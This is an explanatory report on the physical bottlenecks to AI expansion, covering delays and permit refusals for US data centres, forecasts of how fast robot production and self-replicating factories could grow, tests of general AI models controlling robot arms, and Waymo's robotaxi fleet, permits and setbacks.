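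In April 2026, news outlets reported that up to half of the US data centres planned for the year would be late or cancelled. The claim came from Sightline. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, counted at least 16 GW of large data centres due worldwide in 2026. About 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had made no visible progress. Wang expected 30 to 50 per cent of the 16 GW to be delayed past the end of the year, but did not say that developers would cancel those projects.

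Wang does not formally define a delay, but the forecast appears to count capacity as delayed if it is not running by the end of the year its developer announced. Abilene missed its announced dates but not the announced years, so it was on time by this measure. In 2025, 26 per cent of the expected capacity was delayed.

Even with these delays, Wang's forecast implies a boom. If 50 to 70 per cent of the 16 GW arrived on time, that would be about 8 to 11 GW. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) puts the 2025 total at nearly 6 GW, which was a record.

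Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline missed much of the real construction and took too many announcements seriously. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use. They also describe Data City, a planned 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW was due in 2026. Its developer's website has little more than a contact button, and satellite images show no work on the land. Their own forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent over six months.

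They sell a rival dataset, so they have a reason to criticise Sightline. But Wang's numbers do fit together poorly. If construction takes 12 to 18 months and only 5 GW was under way in February, it is hard to see how even 8 GW could be finished by December. The 5 GW figure is probably too low.

Real projects run late too, usually by months. At a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised the first 50 MW within four months. The building went up quickly, but suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the walls. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 or 11 months, which is still quick.

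### Paying to get round the grid

Many builders now generate their own power. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Wang found that sites with their own power, alone or combined with a grid connection, made up less than a tenth of projects but nearly half of announced capacity. Power from on-site gas turbines usually costs more than grid power and is less reliable. The turbines have also become scarce. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15 per cent in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue, which favours the richest companies.

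Others pay to speed up grid expansion. Energy Central reports that QTS, a data-centre company, is paying $55 million to get a power line to its 1 GW campus in Iowa four months early. That is cheap compared with leaving the chips idle. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers needs $30 billion of computing hardware. If that hardware stays useful for five years, each idle month wastes about $500 million, so four months would waste $2 billion. A company that knew about the delay could buy its chips later and lose less, but the delay would still cost it far more than $55 million.

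Batteries and flexible demand help because grids use their full capacity for only a few hours a year. A data centre that runs on batteries or does less computing in those hours puts less strain on the grid. Oracle has agreed to supply batteries to the utility DTE to support its own demand. Texas now requires large new users to agree to cut their consumption when required. To be flexible in this way, a user must buy batteries or lose computing time.

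Imports have eased the transformer shortage. US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Zhou cites. American data centres therefore depend on equipment that a trade dispute could cut off.

Companies also build elsewhere. In March 2026, OpenAI gave up a planned 600 MW expansion at Abilene and said it would put the capacity at other sites. It had more than half a dozen others under development in the US, including one in Wisconsin. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* lists several reasons, including failed financing talks and a wait of about a year for power, by which time Nvidia would be selling much better chips. Within weeks, Microsoft took over the land next door. Crusoe is building Microsoft a 900 MW power plant and two buildings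 there, the first of which should have power in mid-2027 (Crusoe, 2026).

### A refusal in New Mexico

Money has been less help in getting permits. Oracle and the developer STACK planned another data centre for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with two gas power plants of its own, and wanted it running by the end of 2026. The permit applications kept each plant's emissions just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source of pollution, but the state's environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the department ordered a hearing and postponed its decision to July. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons.

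Fuel cells still need a gas pipeline, and the New Mexico State Land Office had refused on 20 March to let Transwestern's pipeline cross state land. Transwestern had to look for another route and lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. It missed the May deadline for that approval after it and Oracle had tried to get an extension. The federal energy regulator then opened a full review and asked for routes that avoid state land. Transwestern replied that no viable one existed.

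In June, Oracle still told investors it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects a very large amount of computing there by the end of 2028. By either estimate, the site will be at least about two years late, even though the companies had the money. Switching to cleaner equipment solved only one of their problems.

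Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that moratoriums hardly mattered because they mostly covered places with no data centres. Their example was Maine, where the governor had vetoed a statewide ban and developers planned less than 5 MW anyway. Since then, moratoriums have reached the biggest markets. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to join the grid, and ERCOT stopped approving large ones to switch on. In September he also halted their environmental permits. Data Center Dynamics' *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that Loudoun County in Virginia voted to pause new applications the same month. S&P Global (2026) expects Virginia and Texas to have the highest data-centre power demand of any US states in 2026.

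Texas resumed issuing environmental permits for data centres on 16 November, and Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data centre. But by 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws.

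Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the grid pause does not apply to projects that supply their own power. The exemption gives builders another reason to burn gas on site, which requires the kind of air permits and pipelines that held up the project in New Mexico.

### Forecasts of shortage

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Goldman Sachs's warning that the power shortage could severely limit the AI industry's growth. Epoch AI was less worried. It expected companies to get the chips and capital they needed but thought power might run short by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought.

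A year later, data centres are still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months (about 2.3 times a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven (about 3.3 times a year). Computing capacity has grown faster because chips now do more with each watt, so it could keep growing for a while even if the power supply did not. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in early November the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, had 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone.

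The people who warned about the grid were largely right. PJM, the largest US grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand, and ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. But those who gave the warnings underestimated how many builders would stop waiting for the grid. Epoch AI was right that AI companies would get their chips, though other buyers bore some of the cost through higher memory prices. Epoch AI's warning about 2030 could still come true.

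Money may also become less plentiful. According to Epoch AI's figures, investment by five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow more or draw on savings. But its study of Anthropic's plans in August found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

So far, the limits have delayed the build-out and moved parts of it elsewhere, but have not capped it. Many of the delays were short because companies could pay for turbines, temporary transformers and early places in the queue. None of these remedies needed AI. A cap is most likely to come from refusals, because a company refused permission in one place has to find another, and that gets harder as more large markets stop accepting applications.

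## How fast robots could be built, and build more robots

Data centres are waiting for transformers and gas turbines, which come from factories that people have to build and staff. If robots could do that work and make more robots, a shortage of machines would last only until the robots had built enough factories to end it. This is the strongest reply to the argument that physical throughput limits what AI can do, because the limit would ease faster and faster as the robots multiplied. But ordinary factories have to make the first few million robots, and AI has to control those robots well enough to replace the people who build and staff factories.

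### Robot production today

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world makes and how quickly production has been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids (roughly human-shaped) | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
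| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production continued on this trend, it would reach about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They trust the figure for quadrupeds more, which companies buy for inspection and security.

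Humanoid production has kept growing almost as fast in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 for the year, about three times the 2025 total, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). That is a doubling time of about seven months. But few of these robots make anything. Of the 22,000 that Counterpoint counted in the first half of the year, more than 60 per cent went into entertainment, education, research and data collection. About 4,000 went into manufacturing (13 per cent) and logistics (5 per cent). In December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) that theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the latest growth, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

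### What a surge in demand could do

Demand for robots would be very different if they could do most manual work. Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see how fast robot production might then grow. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the surge in the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the figure rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

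Quadruped production now doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. A surge of wartime size would raise annual growth to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, so production would double about every five to seven months. Production of drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots is growing more slowly today, and would double every 10 to 16 months in such a surge.

These precedents could overstate or understate how fast robots could be built. A wartime government can order a car factory to make tanks, whereas robot makers would have to outbid other buyers. But a machine that replaces manual workers would be worth far more than any tank. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops instead of waiting for factories, and world production of such drones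 passed two million a year.

Humanoids need factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after work began on the site, and Denain and Rivière think a Chinese robot factory could take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an old car plant can take as little as six to ten months.

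The floor-space estimate starts from RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory, which makes 150 to 500 robots a year and aims for 10,000. The estimate assumes it could reach 6,000, at least 12 times its current output. This is plausible, because car factories make about as many cars per square foot. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Labour would hardly be a problem, because about 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

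### The shortage of reducers

A motor spins fast but with little force. At each major joint, a robot therefore needs a reducer, a precise gearbox that trades speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. One kind, the planetary reducer, goes into joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six:

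3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, common in robot elbows, give the same limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year, because the world makes about 2 million reducers a year and each humanoid needs four. That limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so reducers are not holding production back yet. The real limit is lower, because this calculation leaves no reducers for their present customers.

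Other parts would run short later. Current production could supply enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market.

Manufacturers can expand reducer production much more easily than chip production, since reducers need no clean rooms and tolerate errors of micrometres rather than nanometres. Current plans would roughly quadruple production by 2030. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges, but they assume robots with fairly simple hands. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and if other companies copied that design, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers.

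### The range for 2030

The table assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027 and gives the yearly rate of production three years later.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids. The table's figures are lower because manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories. The research firm IDC, which does not assume such a surge, forecasts just over 750,000 humanoids in 2030, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* (2026). That is about 50 per cent higher than IDC's previous forecast.

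Making ten million robots a year would be a huge industry but would add little to the world's labour. If each robot worked around the clock at human speed, it would replace about four employees, so a year's production would do the work of 40 million people, compared with the billions who do physical work today.

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. They also assume that ordinary human engineers and managers, not a superintelligent AI, run the expansion. Their estimates therefore describe how fast production could start and do not apply to a world in which robots already build most of the factories.

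### More output from human workers

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, continues from the point where Denain and Rivière's analysis ends. It describes three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms.

The first stage needs no robots, so it could begin before anyone solves the problems of making them. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would watch what they do, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so good advice might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple it. People who lose desk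 jobs could take up manual work, which might double output again. The product is 12, which they round to about 10. A shorter version of *The Industrial Explosion* forecasts this increase within a few years.

The estimate is probably too high. The best firms may also have better machines and locations, which advice cannot provide. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only a third of the spread between plants to things AI could plausibly replace, such as management. On those figures, AI would raise the average plant's output by about 17 per cent instead of tripling it, and the overall gain would shrink from twelvefold to less than fivefold. The two sources may measure productivity differently, but the gap between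 their figures is large. The former office workers would also need tools and buildings, which is the limit this stage was supposed to get around.

Directing machines better could still help a great deal where they sit idle at night or break down often, but it would help least where they already run at full capacity.

### Factories that copy themselves

In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the work of making more robots, including mining, metalworking and construction. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would double in about a year.

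Davidson and Hadshar start from US manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, it would take about two years to double them. They suppose that superhuman management could speed this up two- to fourfold, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

The other way to estimate the doubling time starts with a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots also requires new factories, and rushing their construction is expensive. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight.

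They call the document a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Their final estimate is also less precise than "one year" suggests, because at one point they expect the first doublings to take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

Doublings would then get faster as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take three years in all, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. They call this an explosion because the total time would never exceed six years, however many doublings were added, though limits on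 energy or raw materials would stop the process at some point.

The estimate for the final stage, by far the most speculative of the three, is based on animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so physics allows small, complicated things with brains to copy themselves that fast. But this is little evidence that anyone can design a machine as small as a fly that also builds power stations.

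### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder avoids most of these guesses by using official statistics on what industries buy from one another. An input-output table lists, in one column per industry, what that industry needs to produce a dollar's worth of goods. The aluminium column shows how many cents' worth of electricity, ore and machining are needed, and the aircraft column shows how many cents' worth of aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder uses US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries.

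The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find such an economy's maximum growth rate. In a made-up economy with 100 identical machines, each machine can produce either one ton of steel or one new machine a year, and each new machine takes half a ton of steel. If 80 machines build machines and 20 make steel, there is only enough steel for 40 new machines. The best split is 67 and 33, which gives 67 new machines. If 10 old ones wear out, the stock grows at a rate of 57 per cent a year. With continuous reinvestment, a stock that grows at a rate g doubles in 0.69/g years, or 1.2 years here.

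For 400 industries, let x be the list of their yearly outputs. If nobody consumes anything, then

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Table A contains the materials each industry uses up, D contains the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B contains the equipment and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output. Von Neumann's method finds the largest growth rate g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. Only that mix, which includes a lot of machinery and construction, can grow at this rate.

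Binder then adds the cost of replacing workers with robots and computers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series behind his August 2026 essay, he assumes a $30,000 robot that does the work of about four people. The table shows doubling times in months, calculated from his growth rates. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
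|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuels need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Equipment takes one month to install, buildings take six | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Most of the estimates put the doubling time close to a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because the US consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and because more factories would be useless without more workers. In Binder's economy, the factories make the workers too. An economy that reinvests only half of its output would grow about half as fast, with a doubling time of 20 months by Binder's estimate.

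Construction delays slow growth because a half-finished factory produces nothing. If a stock of machines could grow at a rate k without delays, and each new machine takes L years to start working, the actual growth rate g satisfies g·e^(gL) = k. With k = 0.8 and a delay of six months, g is about 0.6, so the doubling time rises from 10 months to 14. If better technology doubled k to 1.6, g would rise only to about 0.98, because the same delay reduces growth by a larger percentage when k is higher.

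The result does not depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the simplest version for 18 rich countries, and the doubling time averaged 1.3 years, excluding two countries with unreliable figures. He also thinks the estimate is too cautious. A factory without people needs no offices or canteens, and some methods from 1947 would become attractive again because they use more labour and less machinery. He estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to four to eight months, but he calls that part of the series a grab bag of uncertain effects.

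### The slower first years

Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of US output, but would need to make up about 17 per cent for the economy to grow as fast as possible. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how quickly the economy could change while people keep consuming as much as they do now. He measures the economy's size by energy production, which everything else needs and which takes a lot of capital to expand.

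If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to start working, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. So although the model starts with AI that can already do all human work, the physical economy would grow only moderately for the first few years. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year, which is roughly compatible with Denain and Rivière's more optimistic figures, allowing for the time needed to build the first robot factories.

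The model could miss a shortage of a single part. It uses averages over whole industries (71 for the transition), so it can show a shortage of machinery but not of planetary reducers. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem for advanced chips, which only a few very complex factories can make. Binder replied that chips were too small a share of the necessary capital to hold growth back, but admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail and that the tables might hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. The shortage of electrical transformers for data centres suggests that the concern is justified, because cheap parts can delay very expensive projects. Such shortages would prolong the early phase, though robots could later help to end them.

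Natural resources pose less of a problem. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, and even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold. Binder estimates that switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which he agrees isn't enough.

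Another objection is that nobody would want so many goods. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Countries and companies might also keep reinvesting to avoid falling behind their rivals.

Many economists accept that growth would soar if machines did everything. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automated production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments and finds explosive growth plausible, but high confidence in it unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. A person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it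 is. The criticism is fair because the calculation assumes full automation and does not examine whether it will happen.

### One task in twenty

On the weak-link view, the few tasks that still need people will limit output even if robots can do almost everything else. Binder considers this a minor problem. He argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers.

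Imagine 100 workers spread evenly over 20 tasks, five on each. Machines take over 19 of the tasks, and the 95 people who did them move to the last one. That task now has 100 workers instead of five, so they can do 20 times as much of it. If machines also do 20 times as much of each of the other tasks, total output rises twentyfold.

Binder's claim does not depend on σ and holds even if the tasks are perfect complements (σ = 0). Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula gives a much smaller increase because it holds the amount of the remaining task fixed. Under that formula, with σ = 0.3, free labour for 95 per cent of the economy raises output only 3.6-fold. The disagreement is over whether the people whose jobs disappear can do the remaining work.

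Whether moving people to the remaining tasks raises output depends on the work. A former accountant could learn to load a machine within days, but not to perform surgery. If the last task is waiting to see whether patients in a 52-week trial get better or worse, extra people cannot speed it up. The number of tasks left is also a poor guide to how much output can rise. If the one remaining task already employs half of all workers, moving everyone else to it can only double its workforce, and so only double output.

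Binder also expects someone to automate the last tasks before the economy has grown twentyfold. By his figures for the slow start, that much growth would take about ten years, which would give engineers a long time to work on a few valuable problems. That time would not help with a task that the law reserves for people.

### Can a general AI run a robot?

Binder expects robots to follow almost automatically from AI that can do all cognitive work, because some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require much of the spatial reasoning and physical prediction that a robot needs. He also thinks the hardware is already good enough and that robots have lacked skilled control. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and surgeons use them to operate.

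The best test so far comes from Apple's *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which connected Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model, to a robot arm with a simple two-fingered gripper. Claude had cameras and a way to run code, but no examples of the tasks and no ready-made skills such as grasping. It completed 104 of 108 trials of tasks such as pouring cubes onto a plate or putting every tool except the hammer into a bin. Two leading models built for robots completed 49 and 30. The comparison slightly favoured Claude, because it could restart the arm after a collision, while a collision ended the other models' trials. Without restarts, Claude still completed 94.

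Claude also found ways around its limited hardware, such as using a wooden spoon to tip an out-of-reach bottle towards itself. Bagherieh and colleagues ran different models with the same equipment on a set of simulated tasks. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts and the older Opus 4.5 in 35 per cent. This is strong evidence for Binder's premise, because better general models were better at controlling robots.

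The arm was slow, however. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the arm was idle for 211 of them while Claude reasoned. Claude took 182 seconds to put a cube and a banana into a bowl, which one of the specialised models did in 30. Claude also couldn't change a movement that had already started, so it would struggle with a moving target or an object that slips. Faster models would remove most of the waiting, but even with instant reasoning the average successful trial would take 69 seconds.

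In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) examined the individual actions of another general model, GPT-6 Astra, on 12 sets of robot tasks. Confusing objects or doing things in the wrong order accounted for only 0.2 per cent of its failed actions. Most failures happened when it tried to grip something, line up parts that fit tightly or avoid bumping into clutter. It recovered from 58 per cent of failures before the end of the task. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), a general model that had to set the robot's joints directly succeeded in only 20 per cent of attempts. General models choose the right action much more reliably than they carry out the finest movements. Specialised models also have trouble with precision. In *X2Real* (2026), they often got through the early steps of a long task but failed at the last ones, which required precise movements.

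The difficulty of making robot hands may explain part of this. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and nobody has made sensors that small that can withstand heavy use. Binder replies that amputees have farmed and welded with two rigid hooks. Apple's results with two fingers support his argument for handling objects on a table, but not yet for fitting a wiring harness into a car.

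Factories use robots for much simpler work. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about 15 humanoids that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They succeed more than 98 per cent of the time but need 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. Training them took some 15,000 practice grasps. According to the report, robots will probably need at least another eight years to take on harder jobs in car making, such as welding and wiring. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech, a large Chinese manufacturer, put its robots at 30 to 50 per cent of a worker's productivity early in 2026 and aimed for 80 per cent by 2027.

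At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot made by Figure spent 11 months putting sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, it loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, and did no other task. Its successor arrived in June 2026 to do a harder job, sorting mixed parts from large containers onto trolleys in the right order, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026).

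Binder's forecast depends less on how fast robots work than on how much work still needs a person. A robot that works at half speed costs twice as much per task, but even if robots and computers cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time at today's working hours rises only from 1.2 to 2.1 years. If the Chinese robots took 40 seconds per part and failed at 2 per cent of parts, 15 of them would need help 27 times an hour. One attendant could manage that if each problem took about two minutes. But the robots are slow, and 15 of them do the work of only about six skilled workers, so roughly one job in six would remain. That share would shrink quickly if the robots became faster and failed less often.

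Robots do about half of all tasks in Hyundai's Singapore factory, one of the most automated in the car industry. Samsung plans to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, with humanoid robots on the assembly lines and AI agents in place of foremen.

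## Robotaxis and their need for vehicles, permits and a legal driver

Unlike a robot in a car factory, which works for one owner on private ground, a robotaxi (a taxi without a human driver) works on public streets, so its operator needs other people's permission as well as vehicles. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest robotaxi company in the United States, and it faces all four limits.

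### Half a million rides a week

In October 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana set a target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What's Next* (2025). The table shows the company's progress. The ride figures for 2023 and April 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and those for 2024 and February 2026 from Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The 2024 figure is an average based on about 5 million rides that year. The October 2026 figures and the fleet plans come from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which relays a report by the news site Semafor based on unnamed sources. The December 2025 fleet figure is the number of cars covered by a recall.

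| Date | Paid rides a week | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | – |
| 2024 | 96,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | – |
| December 2025 | – | 3,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | – |
| October 2026 | More than 500,000 | 4,000 |
| Goal for the end of 2026 | 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Goal for the end of 2027 | – | 20,000 |

Waymo's rides grew 25-fold in the two years to April 2025, but only doubled in the next year and a half. eWeek had calculated that at the earlier rate Waymo would reach a million rides a week by early 2026.

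In October, each Waymo car gave about 125 rides a week. At that rate, a million rides a week would take 8,000 cars, which is the number Waymo reportedly wants by the end of the year. But InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027* put the fleet at around 4,000 in November. Waymo took about ten months to add its last thousand cars, so it will almost certainly miss both the ride goal and the fleet goal.

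Lack of money is not the reason. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February. Ramirez reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000* that the company borrowed another $5 billion in October.

### Cars, tariffs and empty miles

Waymo adds its own sensors and computers to cars that other companies build. Most of its fleet used to be Jaguars. In May 2026, it introduced the Ojai, a cheaper van from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. The United States imposed a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024, which greatly reduces the price advantage of such a van. A federal ban on Chinese software in connected cars begins with 2027 models.

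Waymo is therefore counting on the Ioniq 5, which Hyundai builds in Georgia, for larger numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026) reports that Waymo plans to have tens of thousands of robotaxis made each year, but that in July the Ioniq 5 was only starting tests with a safety driver at the wheel. The 12,000 cars Waymo wants to add in 2027 are a few weeks' output for a large car plant. Unlike the makers of humanoid robots, Waymo can draw on an industry that already makes cars by the million. Checking the software in a new model and setting up depots where people clean and charge the cars both take longer than building the cars.

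More cars do not always mean more rides. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed figures that Waymo must report to the state. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18 per cent more than in the previous quarter, while the number of rides fell by 3 per cent. The cars carried no passengers for 47.9 per cent of those miles, up from 41.1 per cent. Some empty miles are always driven on the way to the next customer, but the miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing to serve new areas. In either case, a shortage of cars did not limit Waymo's rides in California that quarter.

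A safety problem probably caused the summer dip in Waymo's California rides. Weekly rides fell from 330,000 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo* reports that Waymo's cars had driven into highway construction zones 13 times, which led to the company's sixth recall. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Summer is also a slow season, but the dip closely matches the freeway pause.

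### Permits in Texas and California

Each US state decides whether cars may operate without a human driver. The Next Web counts 18 states that allow fully driverless commercial services and at least eight where legislation has stalled.

Texas has made it easy to get legal permission to run robotaxis. Since 2017, state law has barred cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles. A 2025 law added a requirement for state authorisation, but a company can get it largely by declaring that its cars are insured and able to obey traffic law. Local objections therefore carry little weight. In November 2025, after Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, Austin's school district asked the company to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped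 school buses*. The pace of Waymo's expansion in Texas depends mostly on how fast it can supply cars and prepare them for a new city.

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether its cars may drive themselves, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Waymo had been testing in San Diego with safety drivers since early 2026. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported the final approval in August. The service opened on 1 September, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), so Waymo was evidently ready and waiting for the permit.

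The August approval covered 18 counties, whereas Waymo had previously reported operating in five. Waymo said it would expand there gradually. Across most of that area, the permit is no longer what limits Waymo's expansion, and the company now has to find enough cars and customers.

### The refusal in New York

New York law requires a human driver, so Waymo needs the state legislature to change the law before it can run a driverless service there. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run driverless pilot services outside New York City. She withdrew the plan on 19 February, as Bloomberg reported in *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Her office said the proposal lacked support, including in the legislature. Transit workers and drivers for ride-hailing apps had campaigned against it. Semafor's *NY Gov. Hochul nixes plans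 for Waymo expansion* (2026) points out that the decision mostly affected places like Buffalo and Rochester, where people rely on cars more than in Manhattan and robotaxis might have been more useful.

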